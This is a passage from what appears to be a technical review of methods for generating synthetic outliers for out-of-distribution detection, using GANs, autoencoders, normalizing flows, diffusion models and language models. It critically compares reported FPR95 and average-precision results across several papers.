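Each remedy adds settings that a developer must choose without knowing the OOD inputs. Fence GAN has three, and the best values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ by a factor of five between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ngo and colleagues describe how they split the data for training and testing, but not which data they used to choose the settings. OMASGAN's procedure is better because it uses only normal data to choose the settings and stopping point. Its results on CIFAR-10 still differed by about 5 percentage points between random seeds, which is most of its reported 7-point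 lead over earlier methods.

MO-GAAL's results also vary between studies. On the Waveform dataset, it scored 83.6% in tests by Liu and colleagues but 60.5% in tests by Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues. On Ionosphere, Liu's group got the lower score, 87.4% compared with 97.3%. The two groups trained and tested differently, so these gaps don't reflect instability alone, but they make rankings from a single paper hard to trust.

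More networks also take longer to train. GSAAL's training time grows with the number of discriminators times the square of the number of data points, and Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues note that deciding when to stop training becomes harder with many networks. A developer who adds generators or discriminators to prevent collapse still has to judge without any OOD inputs whether collapse has happened.

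## Do autoencoders and normalizing flows cover more than GANs?

Variational autoencoders and normalizing flows are generative models that train without a discriminator. Both use maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model's density $q$ to make the normal training data as probable as possible. A flow computes the likelihood exactly, while a variational autoencoder maximizes a lower bound on it. The loss, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[-\log q(x)]$, grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero on any part of the normal data.

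Suppose the normal data form two equal clusters, and the model puts only a small share of its outputs in the second. The table shows how much higher each loss is than a perfect model's, assuming an optimal discriminator for the GAN.

| Share of outputs in the second cluster | Rise in likelihood loss | Rise in GAN part |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.01% | 3.91 | 0.43 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.43 |

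Arjovsky and Bottou point out that dropping a cluster completely makes a likelihood model's loss infinite, but barely raises the loss of a GAN that has already nearly dropped it. They add that maximum likelihood gives only a very small penalty to outputs that look nothing like the normal data.

Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models*, point to another weakness of GANs. In the GAN loss, the term that depends directly on whether the model covers the normal data is an average over those data. This term doesn't contain the generator's outputs, so it adds nothing to the generator's gradient while the discriminator is fixed.

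### Covering the normal data is not covering the outside

Lucas and colleagues note that maximum likelihood measures only how much of the model's probability falls outside the training data, not where it falls. The GAN part has the same limitation for outliers. If a model puts 10% of its outputs outside the normal data and otherwise matches that data perfectly, its loss rises by $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11, whether those outputs surround the normal data or all sit at one point. According to Lucas and colleagues, the model's architecture determines where those outputs fall.

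Likelihood training ensures that a generator covers all of the normal data. To get varied outliers from it, a developer still needs a way to move outside that data in many directions.

### Stepping off the data surface

Vernekar and colleagues do this with a variational autoencoder. For handwritten digits, its encoder turns a 784-pixel image into a code of eight numbers, and its decoder turns the code and a class label back into an image. As the code varies, the decoder's outputs trace an eight-dimensional surface for each class. Vernekar and colleagues assume that normal images lie close to these surfaces and make two kinds of outliers.

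Outliers off the surface start from training images:

1. The encoder turns a training image $x$ into its code.
2. The program computes the decoder's Jacobian at that code. This is a table of 784 by 8 numbers that gives the rate at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. Its eight columns are directions along the surface.
3. The program finds the directions perpendicular to all eight columns. There are $784-8=776$ independent ones.
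4. It picks a random combination $v$ of these directions, with length 1, and adds $s\,v$ to the image, where $s$ is a random number between 0.1 and 1.

For example, if a decoder turns one code number $z$ into two pixel values $(z, z^2)$, its surface is a curve. At $z=1$ the curve runs in the direction $(1,2)$, so $(2,-1)/\sqrt5$ is perpendicular to it. A step of 0.5 in that direction moves the point $(1,1)$ to about $(1.45, 0.78)$, which is off the curve.

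The program generates outliers at the edge of each class by fitting an ellipsoid around 95% of the class's training codes, picking points evenly from the ellipsoid's surface, and decoding them into images. About 5% of the normal codes lie outside the ellipsoid, so some of these outliers may look like legitimate digits.

This procedure avoids mode collapse because no network learns where to put the outliers. The outliers off the surface get their variety from the training set, and those on the ellipsoid surround each class in every direction of the latent code.

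Coverage off the surface is still far from complete. Placing one outlier on either side of each of the 60,000 training digits along each of the 776 directions would take 93 million outliers and still leave out combinations of directions. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation, but report that a few outliers were enough to close the classifier's boundary around the normal data.

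The steps are also very small. The longest changes a typical pixel by 1/28 of the brightness range, and the shortest by less than one of 256 grey levels. Most of the change is in the background. The classifier therefore learns to reject digits with faint noise, which many developers would want it to accept. Accuracy on clean digits fell only from 99.0% to 98.9%, but Vernekar and colleagues didn't test noisy ones.

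### Results for the autoencoder method

The table gives FPR95 for an ordinary classifier, the joint GAN training of Lee and colleagues, and the autoencoder method. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and EMNIST letters are handwritten.

| Normal data | OOD inputs | No outliers | GAN outliers | Autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | EMNIST letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
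| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, five classes | The other five classes | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |

Vernekar and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that their outliers are more diverse and cover the boundary better. But their method also replaces the confidence loss with a reject class, so the gain can't be credited to diversity alone. A test on very distant inputs suggests that this switch mattered. With Fashion-MNIST as normal data, the classifier trained on GAN outliers accepted 99.3% of points on a large sphere around the origin, while the one trained on autoencoder outliers accepted 0.6%. The confidence loss is known to leave classifiers confident far from the data, even when the outliers surround the normal data. Training a reject class on the GAN's outliers would have separated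 the effects of the two changes.

The GAN is also a weak baseline, since training with its outliers did worse than training with none in three of the four rows. Vernekar and colleagues didn't test the two kinds of outliers separately, so we can't tell which kind helped.

Digits 5 to 9 share their strokes and clean backgrounds with digits 0 to 4. A classifier probably learns little about the difference between the two sets from faint background noise, which may be why the method failed on this pair. The 23.0% comes from the better of the two scores that Vernekar and colleagues tried. They tested only greyscale images and left colour photographs for later.

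### Training a flow together with a classifier

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$. It turns an image into a vector $z$ with as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and training makes these vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of an image is

$$q(x)=p_z\big(f(x)\big)\,\Big|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\Big|,$$

where $p_z$ is the Gaussian density and the determinant corrects for stretching. If $f(x)=x/2$ on a line, for example, the density at $x$ is half the Gaussian density at $x/2$. To make a new image, one draws a random $z$ and runs the network backwards.

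A normalizing flow is invertible, so it needs as many random numbers as there are values in its output, which is 12,288 for a colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels. Its outputs therefore aren't confined to a thin surface in the space of possible images, as a GAN's are when its random input is short.

Grcić, Bevandić and Segvić (2020), in *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, kept the shared penalty of Lee and colleagues but replaced the GAN with a flow:

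$$\min_{\theta,\,q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log q(x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

The likelihood term pulls the flow's outputs towards the normal data, and the penalty pushes them towards regions where the classifier's confidence is low. Grcić and colleagues expect the two to balance at the border of the normal data. Unlike in a GAN, the classifier and the flow are trained to minimize the same loss.

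One can again work out the ideal generator for a fixed classifier (the calculation is original here). Setting the derivative with respect to $q(x)$ to a constant gives

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)}{c+\beta K(x)},$$

where $K(x)$ is the penalty at $x$ and $c$ makes $q$ add up to one. The flow can't abandon any place where normal data occur, because the penalty there is finite. It still prefers places where the classifier has little left to learn. In the earlier example of a classifier that is overconfident on half of the region around two clusters, the ideal flow puts about 114 outliers on the other half for every one on the overconfident half. That is better than the ideal GAN's 550 but still very uneven.

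Grcić and colleagues compared the two generators with CIFAR-10 as normal data. The table converts their results to FPR95.

| OOD inputs | No outliers | GAN outliers | Flow outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 86.0% | 87.3% | 85.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 86.0% | 71.9% | 66.3% |
| LSUN scenes | 86.0% | 73.2% | 53.5% |

The flow did better on all three, and AUROC on house numbers rose from 46.2% to 83.0%, although FPR95 barely changed. However, the flow-trained classifier was also more accurate on normal images (86.0% compared with 80.3%), and higher accuracy alone may improve OOD detection. Lee and colleagues had reported 65.0% on Tiny ImageNet for their GAN, slightly better than the flow, but they had tuned the GAN on OOD images, and Grcić and colleagues didn't tune the flow that way.

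### Synthetic patches in street scenes

Flows can make images of different sizes, which suits semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. An OOD object, such as a box on the road, may take up only a small part of the image. Grcić and colleagues train for this case as follows:

1. The flow makes a square patch between 64 and 144 pixels wide.
2. The program pastes the patch at a random place in a street photograph.
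3. The segmentation network learns to label the untouched pixels correctly and to give all classes equal probability inside the patch.
4. The flow learns to give a higher likelihood to the piece of photograph that the patch covered, and to lower the penalty on the patch.

Grcić and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds the anomalous pixels without flagging many normal ones. On photographs of small objects lying on roads, it was 3.9% without outliers, 4.9% with patches of random noise and 6.8% with flow patches. Computing the anomaly score differently at test time raised the result for flow patches to 16.5%. They report no such improvement for the noise patches, so most of the apparent advantage over noise may come from the scoring.

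A later version, NFlowJS, replaced the original penalty with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum. Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024) made this change in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* because the likelihood term sometimes makes the flow produce patches that contain ordinary road or sky. The classifier is rightly confident there, but the original penalty grows without limit as confidence rises, and can make the classifier unsure about normal pixels too. With two classes, raising confidence from 99% to 99.9% increases the original penalty from 1.61 to 2.76, but the new penalty only from 0.19 to 0.21.

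Their comparison of generators is the clearest evidence here that a flow makes better outliers than a GAN. Average precision with flow patches was 61.4% on large anomalies and 94.9% on small obstacles, compared with 56.1% and 80.8% with GAN patches. Synthetic feature vectors drawn from Gaussians did about as well as the GAN.

Grcić and colleagues attribute the advantage to coverage, arguing that the likelihood term makes the outliers reach all modes of the normal distribution, while fooling a discriminator does not. They are right about coverage of the normal data, but this doesn't establish that the outliers surround that data, and the experiments didn't measure variety. The type of flow also mattered, since results were worse with the older Real NVP. The researchers acknowledge that the patches vary less than the images in a typical collected dataset.

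### Flow patches against real negatives

If flow patches covered the space outside the training distribution well, they should work about as well as real photographs of other objects. The evidence is mixed. In *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data*, Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2023) trained the same detectors with each kind of negative and tested them on StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes. NFlowJS allows a similar comparison on aerial photographs, with boats and harbours as the anomalies. The table shows average precision.

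| Test images | Detector | Real negatives | Flow patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | Outlier head | 24.6% | 12.1% |
| StreetHazards | DenseHybrid | 23.8% | 16.7% |
| Aerial photographs | NFlowJS | 38.4% | 44.1% |

DenseHybrid combines a density estimate with an outlier head, an extra output that estimates whether each pixel is an outlier. The normalizing flow used for the outlier head was trained only to imitate normal patches, so no loss term pushed its outputs away from them.

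The real negatives were objects cut from ADE20k, a general collection of photographs. Delić and colleagues warn that these objects may resemble the test anomalies, which would exaggerate the benefit of real negatives on street scenes. The objects were a poor match for the aerial test because ADE20k's photographs were taken from the ground. Flow patches may therefore be most useful where no suitable collection of photographs exists.

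The choice of network also makes a large difference. NFlowJS reached 22.2% on StreetHazards with a DenseNet-121 network, higher than any method that used real negatives in the same comparison. Delić and colleagues repeated NFlowJS with a smaller, faster network and got 12.1%.

### Flow samples in feature space

*Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues, 2023) applies a normalizing flow to features instead of pixels. An object detector draws boxes around possible objects and computes a feature vector for each box. The paper's method, Flow Feature Synthesis (FFS), fits one flow to the vectors of all normal classes. It then draws many vectors from the flow, for example 200, computes the likelihood of each, and keeps the least likely one as an outlier. An energy-based loss trains the detector to separate these outliers from normal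 objects.

An earlier method, VOS, fits a separate Gaussian to each class, so an outlier for one class can land inside another. The flow avoids this because it models the density of all classes together. With 20 classes of everyday objects as normal data and other objects from the MS-COCO photographs as OOD inputs, FPR95 was 44.2% for FFS, 47.8% for VOS and 60.9% for outliers from a GAN. The GAN made whole images instead of feature vectors, so the comparison doesn't show what the flow alone contributed.

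Kumar and colleagues also tested a version of VOS that discards any outlier more likely under another class. FPR95 was 48.2% for VOS, 45.6% for VOS with this check and 44.2% for FFS. The check therefore achieved nearly two thirds of FFS's improvement over VOS without a flow. However, it tripled VOS's training time to 7.4 hours, while FFS took 2.2 hours.

The number of vectors drawn controls how far the outliers lie from the normal data. Drawing more improved detection at first, then made it worse, probably because the least likely vector was too far away. Keeping more of the vectors also made detection worse, because some lay among normal objects. Kumar and colleagues also tried moving vectors towards the likelihood of the least likely normal object. This did worse than keeping the least likely vector, and they suggest that outliers close to the boundary may not represent enough of the space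 beyond it.

The flow in FFS is meant to discourage mode collapse, but picking the least likely vectors can make the outliers less diverse again. Suppose two classes are equally common and form round Gaussian clusters in ten dimensions, far apart, one twice as wide as the other. The wider cluster has a much lower density, so the least likely vectors nearly always come from it. If FFS keeps the least likely of 200 vectors, about 150 outliers come from the wider cluster for every one from the tighter, even though the flow covers both classes (this calculation is also original to this report). Selecting separately within each class would avoid this.

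FFS also avoids OOD inputs that its density model rates as likely, a weakness it shares with the complement generator of Dai and colleagues. *FlowGuard* (2026) cites house numbers and CIFAR-10 as a case where generative models can rate OOD inputs as likely. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows in a synthetic example that a standard density estimate often overestimates the likelihood of OOD points.

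Recent papers often use flows to score inputs rather than to make outliers. *FlowGuard* flags suspicious queries to a network-security system this way, and *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) fits a flow to the features of normal medical images. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes synthetic outliers, but with a sampling algorithm that moves step by step through feature space.

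*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) returns to uniform scattering and combines it with known anomalies. If a share $s$ of the negatives comes from known anomalies with density $h$, and the rest is uniform over a space of volume 1, the combined density is $s\,h(x)+(1-s)$. With $s=0.5$, it is at least 0.5 everywhere, even where there are no known anomalies. Maximum likelihood provides no such minimum outside the normal data. But uniform scattering remains impractical in high dimensions.

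## How varied are outliers made by diffusion and language models?

The GANs, autoencoders and flows described so far were trained mainly on normal data, so each needed an extra method to generate samples outside it. A pretrained diffusion model doesn't. Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image model used in most of this work, was trained on five billion captioned images and can already produce many kinds of picture outside a developer's normal data. The developer only has to choose what to generate, but if those choices cover a narrow range, the outliers will too.

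### From a condition to an image

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each image, called a latent. In training, the program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e)\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy latent, $t$ is the noise level and $e$ is the condition, a set of vectors that a text encoder computes from the caption. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise over about 50 steps, and decodes the result into pixels. The same condition gives a different image for each starting noise.

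A developer can write the condition as text, such as "a photo of a penguin", or take a prompt that names a normal class and replace the class name's vector with a new vector that corresponds to no word. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) use the second approach in Dream-OOD, the method they present in *Dream the Impossible*. They argue that nobody can list the exponentially many possible outliers in words, especially those at the edge of the normal data.

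### Guidance makes images more alike

Image generators usually strengthen the condition with a technique called guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the condition and once with an empty condition $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

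With $w=1$ this is the ordinary prediction. A higher $w$ makes the images fit the condition more closely, but also makes them more alike.

A one-dimensional example (not taken from the papers) shows how strongly guidance can reduce variety. Suppose all images follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 2, and the images that fit the condition follow a Gaussian with the same centre and standard deviation 1. If the network predicts perfectly and all randomness comes from the starting noise, the generated images have a standard deviation of $2^{1-w}$. This equals 1 without extra guidance, 0.5 at $w=2$ and about 0.01 at $w=7.5$, a common setting. Real images are far more complicated, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

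This trade of variety for fidelity is well known in image generation. How much it makes generated outliers less useful is less certain, because none of the detection results below isolates its effect.

Two samplers, CADS and particle guidance, are meant to restore the variety. CADS adds noise to the condition in the early steps and gradually removes it, while particle guidance generates several images together and pushes them apart. None of the four outlier methods compared here uses either sampler. Pushing images apart, like the scattering term in OMASGAN, wouldn't ensure that they surround the normal data.

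### Conditions that start near class names

Dream-OOD makes its conditions from the normal images:

1. An image encoder learns to turn each normal image into a vector of length 1 that points in nearly the same direction as the text encoder's vector for its class name.
2. The program measures each vector's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A large distance suggests that the image lies at the edge of the normal data.
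3. Around each edge vector it draws several new vectors from a Gaussian and keeps the one farthest from the normal data.
4. It rescales that vector to the length of the class name's vector, puts it in the prompt in place of the class name, and generates an image.

The loss in the first step is a softmax over the similarities between an image and all the class names. Du and colleagues point out that it favours compact clusters, which they want because they make the sparse regions easier to find. The drawback is that every outlier condition begins close to the name of a normal class.

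The conditions still differ. Stable Diffusion's text vectors have 768 numbers, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of, for example, 0.03 in each number has a length of about 0.83. Two noisy copies of the same vector then have a cosine similarity of only 0.59. But different conditions can produce similar images, so the spread of the vectors doesn't measure how varied the outliers are.

Starting too close to the class names can also produce images that are not outliers. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by decoding selected vectors of normal images without moving them first. A detector trained on these images had an FPR95 of 99.6% and an AUROC of 7.8%, far worse than chance, probably because it had learned to reject images that looked normal.

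Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) also object, in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that nothing in Dream-OOD's training ensures that its image vectors match the vectors Stable Diffusion uses. Stable Diffusion may therefore produce something else from a vector that the encoder places inside a class, or an ordinary member of the class from a vector outside it. Their description of Dream-OOD as fitting a spherical Gaussian to each class isn't quite accurate. The loss favours round clusters, but the sampling relies on distances to neighbours.

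### Crossing into another class

BOOD, the method of Liao and colleagues, uses the same kind of encoder as Dream-OOD but looks for boundaries between normal classes. It moves a normal vector $z$ with label $y$ by repeating

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\,\ell(f(z),y)\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ its loss. Each repetition shifts every number in the vector by $\alpha=0.015$ in the direction that makes the classifier less sure of the right label. BOOD counts the steps until the predicted class changes, and selects the 5% of normal vectors that need the fewest. It moves those across the boundary, takes two more steps, and uses the results as conditions.

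The outliers therefore fall mostly in the gaps between normal classes. But a vector that leaves one class may enter the next and produce a normal image again. Liao and colleagues tried zero to five extra steps and found that two worked best.

Liao and colleagues used BOOD to generate 100,000 images from only about 2,500 conditions. The roughly 40 images from each condition differ only in their starting noise. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so the selected 5% amounts to 2,500 vectors, or 25 per class on average. The procedure has no random step, so each vector gives one condition. The paper's storage figures support the estimate of 2,500. BOOD's vectors took up 7.32 MB, the size of 2,500 vectors of 768 four-byte numbers. Dream-OOD's took up 2.9 GB, enough for about a million.

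BOOD still detected OOD inputs much better than Dream-OOD, with an average FPR95 of 10.7% compared with 40.3% on CIFAR-100. So the number of different conditions is a poor predictor of how useful the outliers are.

Two comparisons in BOOD's experiments suggest that location matters more than variety. When Liao and colleagues moved randomly chosen normal vectors across the boundary, FPR95 was 44.3%, although random starting points should be at least as varied as the selected ones. They also compared three ways of moving the vectors. FPR95 was 40.5% when they moved vectors away from the centre of their class, 19.0% when they added Gaussian noise, and 10.7% when they moved vectors across the boundary.

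The noise result also helps explain BOOD's lead over Dream-OOD. Dream-OOD adds Gaussian noise too, so nearly three quarters of that lead must come from the choice of starting vectors or some other detail of training, rather than from the direction in which BOOD moves the vectors.

Liao and colleagues came closest to testing diversity when they varied the share of vectors they select. They compared 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and a moderate share gave the best detection. They suggest that a very small share limits the diversity of the images, while a large one includes vectors too far from the boundary. They report only detection results for this test, so we can't tell from it whether the images became less varied.

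### Following the shape of each class

Doorenbos and colleagues' method, NCIS, searches for the conditioning vector with which Stable Diffusion would best reproduce each normal image, so it needs no separate image encoder. The search starts from the vector for the class name and adjusts it to lower the noise-prediction loss. It stops after three iterations to keep the vector close to its starting point. Even with so few iterations, the search took about 13 hours on eight large processors for CIFAR-100.

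NCIS then learns the shape of the region that these conditions occupy. For example, suppose the normal conditions lie on the curve $(x,x^2)$. The function that turns $(x,y)$ into $(x,\,y-x^2)$ flattens the curve, so the second number is 0 for every normal condition. To make an outlier, one can choose a point whose second number is not 0, such as $(1,\,0.5)$, and reverse the function. This gives $(1,\,1.5)$, which is off the original curve.

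NCIS learns an invertible function of this kind with a separate setting for each class. The function can shift and rotate the space but not shrink it, because shrinking would let the network reduce all the numbers to nearly zero without learning anything about the class. After flattening, NCIS fits a Gaussian to each class, draws points from the Gaussian's low-probability region, and converts them back into conditions.

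The resulting images include a leopard-print boot for the class "leopard" and a green clay hamster. Doorenbos and colleagues call the outliers diverse and show examples, but their experiments measure detection rather than diversity. The setting $\lambda$ controls how far the outliers lie from normal conditions. Detection improved as the outliers got closer, until they became too similar to the training data. Using more outliers also improved detection, with no sign of an early plateau.

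### Keeping the latent instead of the image

In *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, Gao, He and Pu (2024) generate outliers with Stable Diffusion but don't decode them into pixels. They take vectors of normal images from a pretrained vision network, find those farthest from their neighbours, and rescale them to the length of the class names' text vectors. They then draw new vectors from a Gaussian around each one and condition Stable Diffusion on those farthest from the normal data. Unlike Dream-OOD, they don't first train the image vectors to line up with the text vectors, so the direction of a condition may carry little meaning for Stable Diffusion.

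Their method keeps the latent and averages it over two of its three dimensions. Stable Diffusion's latent for a standard image has 4 by 64 by 64 numbers, and averaging reduces these to 64, which could remove much of the variety among the latents. They use 300 such outliers, or three per class for CIFAR-100. A training loss then makes the classifier's features for normal images as independent as possible of the outliers. The classifier also learns to imitate the larger pretrained network.

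Gao and colleagues expect their latents to produce more diverse outliers, but the detection results provide little support for that. The table shows average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 as they add each part of their method. The last row gives both their best run and the average of three runs.

| Training | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with the energy score | 55.8% |
| Imitating the larger network, no outliers | 51.5% |
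| Also with noisy vectors as outliers | 48.7% |
| Also with diffusion latents as outliers | 47.0% best, 51.3% average |

On average, the complete method did no better than imitation alone. With both kinds of outliers but no imitation, FPR95 was 55.9%, the same as for the ordinary classifier. The improvement on CIFAR-10, from 23.2% to 17.9%, varied much less between runs, but the paper gives no similar breakdown of it.

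### How much of the improvement comes from placement?

The other three methods use the same test sets, so their results are comparable. The table gives average FPR95. VOS and NPOS place synthetic vectors in sparse parts of feature space. The GAN is by Lee and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best compared method without outliers | 65.7% | 41.2% |
| GAN | 87.4% | 85.4% |
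| VOS | 74.0% | 49.0% |
| NPOS | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 38.8% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 35.4% |
| NCIS | 10.8% | 33.9% |

The diffusion methods did much better than the GAN, but on ImageNet-100 they beat the best method without outliers by only 2 to 7 percentage points. They also differed little from each other on harder OOD inputs. On two test sets of classes similar to those in ImageNet-100, BOOD's average FPR95 was 64.9% and Dream-OOD's was 67.2%.

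The large improvements on CIFAR-100 have an unexpected partial explanation. Its images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so generated images have to shrink before training. Two common methods of shrinking are nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels, and bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring ones. Doorenbos and colleagues started from Dream-OOD's conditions and changed one thing at a time, always with 6,400 outliers:

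| Change | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Dream-OOD's conditions, nearest-neighbour resizing | 48.8% |
| Bilinear resizing | 33.5% |
| A flat region fitted to each class | 29.5% |
| Conditions fitted to the images by Stable Diffusion | 20.2% |
| A curved region fitted to each class | 18.6% |
| Both kinds of resizing, chosen at random | 12.8% |

The two changes to resizing lowered FPR95 by 21.1 points, and the three changes to where the conditions lie lowered it by 14.9. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely more on low-level statistics, such as traces of resizing, than on what the images show. This may also explain why Dream-OOD classified only 1.1% of iSUN images as normal, but 24.3% of LSUN images and 70.9% of Places365 images, although all three sets contain photographs of scenes.

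The last row comes closest to a controlled test of variety in these experiments, because the generated pictures stayed the same and only their processing became more varied. Outliers that show many subjects can evidently still lack variety if they all share the same traces of processing, and a score that measures variety by subject would not detect this.

Both BOOD and NCIS depend on what Stable Diffusion can generate. Liao and colleagues expect worse results on data that differ greatly from its training images, and Doorenbos and colleagues give medical imaging as an example of a field where it can't produce realistic outliers.

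### What a list of 90 prompts contains

Outliers generated from text prompts can only be as varied as the list of prompts. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene and used the 90 classes it returned. They used Stable Diffusion to paint these objects into street photographs, either over a normal object or on an empty part of the road. With another model, Grounding DINO, they checked each result and drew a box around the object. They then trained object detectors with one extra class for all outliers, which works like a reject class.

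The list is less varied than its length suggests. Sixty-two of the 90 classes are animals. Three are pylons that differ only in size, and "cavy" and "guinea pig" are two names for much the same animal. The list contains no ladder, mattress or fallen branch.

Stable Diffusion also failed to follow some of the prompts. When Ilyas and colleagues used it to replace 9,952 cars with unusual objects, 1,307 of the replacements (13%) were still cars. Without a check for this, the detector would have learned to treat these cars as outliers. Restoring the original images raised average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Average precision is high when the detector's boxes fit the objects closely and few are false alarms.

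### Removing classes from the list

Twenty of the 90 classes also occur in the test photographs. Nine are road debris, such as tyres and cardboard, and eleven are animals. Ilyas and colleagues removed these 20 classes and again trained DINO-DETR, a detector that uses only images, and Grounding DINO, which also uses text. For comparison, they trained both detectors after instead removing 20 classes that don't occur in the tests, such as vacuum cleaners and printers. The table shows average precision on two benchmarks.

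| Detector | Classes removed | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR | None | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| DINO-DETR | 20 that occur in the tests | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| DINO-DETR | 20 others | 25.9% | 31.5% |
| Grounding DINO | None | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Grounding DINO | 20 that occur in the tests | 28.4% | 25.6% |
| Grounding DINO | 20 others | 27.7% | 25.1% |

On a third benchmark, RoadObstacle, DINO-DETR fell from 48.7% to 47.2% without the overlapping classes and to 48.3% without the others. Across the three benchmarks, its largest loss was 1.5 points without the overlapping classes and less than 1 point without the others.

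Removing the kinds of object that appear in the tests from the training data didn't hurt the detectors much more than removing kinds that don't, such as vacuum cleaners. For Grounding DINO, the largest loss, 4.1 points on LostAndFound, came from removing classes that don't occur in the tests. This suggests that the detectors' success didn't depend mainly on training with the same kinds of object as in the tests. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the detectors generalise to new kinds of object and that the losses come from reduced diversity.

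The first conclusion is the stronger one, but removing eleven animals leaves 51 others, so a detector may still have trained on animals similar to the removed ones. DINO-DETR lost only 0.2 points on RoadAnomaly, where the overlapping classes are animals, but 1.5 points on each of the two benchmarks with road debris, for which the list has fewer substitutes. A stricter test would remove all the animals at once.

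The second conclusion is harder to support, because each removal also cut the number of outliers by about 18%. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept all the classes but only 70% of the images with outliers. DINO-DETR then lost 0.5 points on RoadAnomaly, 0.6 on RoadObstacle and 1.2 on LostAndFound. Those losses are at least as large as the ones from removing the 20 other classes, which could therefore come entirely from having fewer outliers. They report no such comparison for Grounding DINO, so its loss of 4.1 points could come from fewer outliers or less variety. Chance may also play a part, since DINO-DETR's results on LostAndFound varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

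For this task, other choices, such as labeling objects accurately, mattered far more than slightly lengthening the list of objects. Training with a quarter of the outlier images raised DINO-DETR's average precision on RoadObstacle from 12.0% to 46.4%, close to the 48.7% with all of them. When Ilyas and colleagues skipped the step that fits the boxes to the painted objects, average precision fell from 46.9% to 1.3%. Leaving objects from the 20 overlapping classes in the images but unlabeled lowered Grounding DINO's result on RoadAnomaly by 9.2 points, about ten times as much as removing those classes.

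### Synthetic text

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3 70B to write outliers for text classifiers, with a fixed prompt format for each task. For OOD text close to the normal data, the prompt includes normal examples. For distant kinds, such as mathematics, the model first writes a few examples, which then go into the prompt for the rest. Abbas and colleagues expect this second stage to increase diversity, but if the first examples are similar, the later ones could be too.

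A filter removes invalid, very long, very short, low-quality and repetitive texts. This reduces duplicates but can't add kinds of text that the model never generated.

They trained a Llama 2 classifier with a reject class on the generated outliers. One normal dataset contained reader comments from news sites, which the classifier sorted into toxic and harmless. The other contained prompts and responses about non-violent unethical behaviour. The table gives FPR95, including for training on real outliers and for the best of four scores that need no outliers.

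| Normal data | OOD text | No outliers | Real outliers | Synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Mathematics problems | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Comments | Programming problems | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Comments | Statements about minorities | 83.8% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| Unethical behaviour | Mathematics problems | 24.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
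| Unethical behaviour | Programming problems | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 22.0% | 55.8% |
| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 50.6% | 66.4% |

Synthetic outliers matched real ones on mathematics and programming but did worse on all four kinds of text close to the normal data, by up to 33.8 points. A lack of variety in the synthetic text could explain this, but the comparison also favours the real outliers, which came from the same datasets as the test inputs. Abbas and colleagues call this an ideal setting that developers rarely have. Real text from a different source would have been a fairer comparison.

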